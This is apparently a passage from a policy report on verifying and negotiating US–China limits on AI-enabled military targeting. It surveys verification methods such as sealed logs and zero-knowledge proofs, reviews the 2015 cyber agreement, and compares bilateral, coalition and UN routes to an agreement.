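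A drone that waits for a person's command can look identical to one that doesn't. An inspector could in principle read the control software, but armed forces would consider that far too intrusive, and they could upload a different version as soon as the inspector left. ICRAC (2018), a committee of scientists and other experts who favour limits on robotic weapons, therefore called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. Decision support is even less visible because it runs on ordinary servers inside a headquarters. Testing would not prove compliance either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests cover only known problems and cannot show that the model in service is the one that was tested.

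Secrecy makes compliance harder to check. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, as summarised in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that arms control often fails because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance also reveals enough to threaten the inspected state's security. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to contrast a missile silo, which has one purpose and stays in place, with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Targeting software resembles the fermenter, because a model that finds rocket launchers can also count lorries in a relief convoy. An inspector who saw how Maven ranks its targets would also learn what American sensors miss.

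Better technology may not make compliance easier to check. Daley, who writes about limits on training advanced AI, describes a loop in which inspectors with better analytical tools can infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected state then releases less, which leaves more doubt, and the other side demands more access. The same could easily happen with targeting records, since even a bare list of approval times would show how fast a staff works.

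Governments have to decide how much doubt about compliance they can accept. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. A framework that depended on full inspections would therefore be a kind of agreement that states have rarely made this century.

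### Methods that could work

The easiest way to check compliance is to read what the other side publishes. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that an army has to build any autonomous weapon into its doctrine, training and organisation, so its documents offer clues about how it would fight. European states already exchange military information under the Vienna Document of 2011, which also provides for notice of exercises and visits by observers. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes similar measures for military AI. But practice can differ from doctrine, as the Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender suggest.

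Demonstrations would reveal a little more. Visiting officers could bring 100 invented target files with 20 planted errors and count how many the hosts' reviewers caught, without seeing any real targets. But the hosts would choose their best reviewers and give them plenty of time. States could also exchange test methods, though a state can adopt a good test and still stage the results. The exchange is still worthwhile because a better test for invented facts in intelligence reports would make another incident like the one with the Chinese ship less likely, whichever country used it.

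Sealed logs are more promising because nobody has to inspect the software. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed them in 2013 for remotely operated weapons, and Altmann explains the steps in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. The weapon separately records when it fired. The attacking state keeps both records and sends only a digital fingerprint of each to an international body, which cannot reconstruct the records from the fingerprints. Months later, when the information no longer matters for the fighting, the body asks for some of the originals and checks them against the fingerprints.

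For a system like Maven, each sealed record would contain the target file and the reviewer's actions. The body would need to open only a small share of them. If an army skipped the review in 50 of 1,000 strikes, a random sample of 60 records would have about a 96% chance of including at least one skipped review. If it skipped only 10, the chance would be about 46%, still above the 29% chance that deterred cheating in the example.

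A fingerprint cannot show that a record was true when it was made. An army could film an officer pressing a button after the software had already decided, or leave some strikes out of the log. Omissions would be risky, since satellites can photograph a crater and the body could ask for the matching fingerprint. The fingerprints would reveal the pace of attacks unless each state sent a fixed number every day and made up the difference with dummies. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study ways of cheating. He suggests that rivals could try the method before they have a treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the fingerprints.

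Wreckage can also help investigators work out whether a drone acted autonomously. Kallenborn notes that a drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly did, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. An unusually fast reaction would also suggest autonomy. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators cannot tell from wreckage how a drone's target got onto a list.

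Cryptographers are trying to find ways to check a secret program without seeing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which the owner of a model publishes a fingerprint of it, and each answer comes with a proof that this exact model produced it. A rival could then be sure that nobody had swapped the model after a test. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) offers a method for proving that a secret system obeys a public rule. The rule must be precise, so such a proof might be possible for "never release a target whose latest image is over a year old" but not for "never mistake a school for a barracks."

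*Beyond Training* (2026) rates these proofs as still needing research, because for the largest models they take orders of magnitude more time and computing power than is commercially viable. Models that only recognise objects are much smaller, so proofs for them may be practical sooner. Secure hardware is an alternative that needs fewer resources. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites results in which two older image-recognition models needed between 1.05 and 2.13 times the usual resources to run on such hardware. But both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Beijing is unlikely to trust an American one. Neither method can show whether an officer read the file.

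Much other recent work concerns the data centres that train the largest models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent ways to check such training, including features built into chips and devices that monitor the traffic between them. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and many of the devices do not exist yet. A program that ranks targets needs far less computing power, and a recognition model can run inside a drone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors' physical access can often replace missing technology, but few armed forces would let a rival into the building where they choose targets.

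Two of the six methods, whistleblowing and staff interviews, need no new technology and could apply to targeting. Insiders have already supplied most of what the public knows about Lavender and the Chinese ship. But talking to journalists is much riskier in China than in the United States, so whistleblowing would probably expose more American violations than Chinese ones.

Finally, an outside body could do the checking. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied 99 inspection arrangements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. International bodies handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, which a state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The nuclear inspectorate carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre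 (2026) at Uppsala University, but nobody has yet trained an equivalent staff for military AI.

| Method | What it could show | Main limit | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What officers are supposed to do | Practice may differ | Yes |
| Demonstrations | How a review works under good conditions | The host chooses the staff and the software | Yes |
| Exchange of test methods | What errors each side looks for | A state can stage its results | Yes |
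| Sealed logs | Whether anyone changed a record later | The record may have been false from the start | After trials |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Which model gave an answer, or whether it followed a precise rule | Cost, and no evidence about human judgment | Only for small models |
| Third-party review | Whether a suspicion is justified | No trained inspectorate, and fear of espionage | No |

A promise to notify a rival requires almost no verification measures. If a government was promised a warning but sees foreign aircraft circling its ship without receiving one, it knows that its rival has broken the promise.

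### The record of the 2015 cyber agreement

Sceptics doubt that China would keep such promises, and often cite the 2015 agreement on trade secrets. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to conduct or knowingly support online theft for their companies' benefit. The threat of sanctions probably helped bring about the agreement. According to Morrison's *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (2019), press reports that Obama was considering sanctions appear to have prompted Beijing to send a high-level delegation for four days of talks. The two sides also set up a hotline and two working groups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

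The theft did fall. FireEye, an American security company, examined 182 break-ins by 72 Chinese groups. The Cipher Brief gives its count as more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, and only a handful after the agreement. More than half of the decline came before the presidents met, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control Treaties*, Porter (2017), who worked for FireEye, conceded that the hackers might have become stealthier or moved on to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. But he considered it almost certain that theft on the old scale could not have continued unnoticed. Some of the theft may also have shifted to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven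 months of 2016.

The improvement did not last. In early 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of violating the agreement (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Beijing denied the charge, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

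The agreement seems to have reduced theft for a couple of years before it weakened. That is a better record than its reputation suggests, but a rule meant to hold in a crisis would need to last longer. Compliance was also easier to check than it would be under a targeting agreement. Security companies could count the break-ins because the victims were their customers, but nobody outside a targeting staff can count skipped reviews.

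### Whether to talk, sign or refuse

In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, 2026), published shortly before the Beijing summit, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler call military AI the most tractable AI issue between the United States and China, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. They would start with practical questions, such as what happens when one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's. They accept that China's record on the 2015 agreement calls for vigilance, but argue that because the United States already has a policy on military AI, its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without constraining American capabilities. That approach works for notification and shared definitions, but not for limiting the pace of strikes, since such a limit has no effect unless it constrains the countries that accept it.

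MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest arrangement in which technical experts would regularly exchange methods for testing and reducing risks, with no bargaining, no treaty and not even shared norms as a goal. States would make no commitments, so they could not cheat, but they would also have no grounds to complain if the other side ignored the arrangement.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against signing limits on AI. It cites Japan, which left the naval arms treaties in 1934 after the other powers had spent years designing their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban.

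Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject agreements altogether. They expect China to cheat while American law holds the United States to its commitments, and they see no way to inspect a technology that can draft both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. They would rather deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible. The asymmetry they describe is real, since an American commander who skipped reviews might face an inspector general or a leak to the press, and a Chinese one probably would not.

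But their case is mainly against limits on what AI a country may build. A rule that each side must warn the other after an error would leave both free to build what they like and would give China little to exploit. Better verification also would not have helped in one of their own examples, Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, because the other powers knew about the violations and failed to act.

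Dodge and Hochberg also say that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it is behind. That is hard to reconcile with China's refusal to sign even the non-binding text in A Coruña. According to Jin, China found the principles vague, saw nothing in them to offset the lead of countries that started earlier, and wanted room to develop its own systems. Each government thus suspects that rules would lock in the other's advantage, much as Xiao Qian's account of the security dilemma, in her reply to Sisson, would predict.

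Chinese scholars who favour cooperation set conditions. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong insists on reciprocity and warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Xiao suggests joint or parallel exercises on narrow risks that both sides recognise. To meet these conditions, the two governments would have to write the definitions together and open equal numbers of records, using software that engineers from both countries had examined.

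Many states and campaigns want binding law instead. Human Rights Watch argued in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* for a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force, and GIGA, a German research institute, calls voluntary measures such as the American-led declaration clearly insufficient. The recent loss of support for those measures strengthens the case for a treaty. The deaths of children in Minab, who were neither American nor Chinese, strengthen it too, because two great powers bargaining over their own safety have little reason to protect anyone else. The payoff table leaves such people out. But a treaty would not bind the states that refuse to join it, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues against treating a ban as the only result worth having.

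### Which route suits which component

A bilateral agreement is the fastest route because only two governments have to consent, but either can withdraw. The United States and China announced an incident channel four months after agreeing on a dialogue, though they have yet to settle the details. A bilateral agreement suits the incident channel and the shortened risk briefing because both depend on what the two sides fear from each other.

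A coalition of willing states could agree to stronger rules. Wan and colleagues recommend following the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which a group of states began in 2007 because the need for consensus had blocked progress in the CCW. The participants committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions.

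For AI-enabled targeting, a coalition could start with data rules and oversight standards. Allies that plan strikes together depend on each other's target records, so each gains when the others keep theirs up to date. They also buy from the same companies. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and if enough European customers insisted on expiry dates for target records, the supplier would probably add them for all its customers. Küsters and Conradie suggest that the EU or NATO write a standard with incident reporting and disclosure of test results, then offer it to other states as a template. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States could block its version. It could not block an EU standard, but the EU's AI Act exempts defence. Pearson notes that Europe also has to weigh its principles against the risk of falling behind or depending on others for the technology.

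A universal UN process would have the most legitimacy, because the countries where these systems are used would have a say. It would also be the slowest, and governments are already tired of overlapping working groups, according to Just Security. Majority voting would prevent any single state from blocking the result, but the United States and Russia may ignore what the majority decides. They would be more likely to take part if every decision required consensus, though they could then block anything they disliked. A universal process suits minimum duties that every state should accept, such as investigating credible reports of civilian deaths and correcting no-strike lists, along with help for countries that buy their targeting software abroad.

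| Route | Speed | Coverage | Legitimacy | Can one state block it? | Components it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral deal | Months for an outline | Two states | Low among other states | Yes, either party | Incident channel, shortened risk briefings |
| Coalition of the willing | About two years | Members, and perhaps their suppliers | Moderate, and higher with members from several regions | Not if members vote | Data rules, oversight standards |
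| Universal UN process | Several years | Potentially every state | High | Only under consensus | Minimum duties, no-strike lists, help for buyers |

States can use more than one route at a time, and a rule agreed through one can spread to others. China agreed similar terms on hacking with Britain a month after the 2015 agreement, and the G20 accepted the same norm that November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the United States and China settled on a definition of an AI incident and a format for the first message, other pairs of rivals, such as India and Pakistan, could copy both without waiting for the talks in Geneva.
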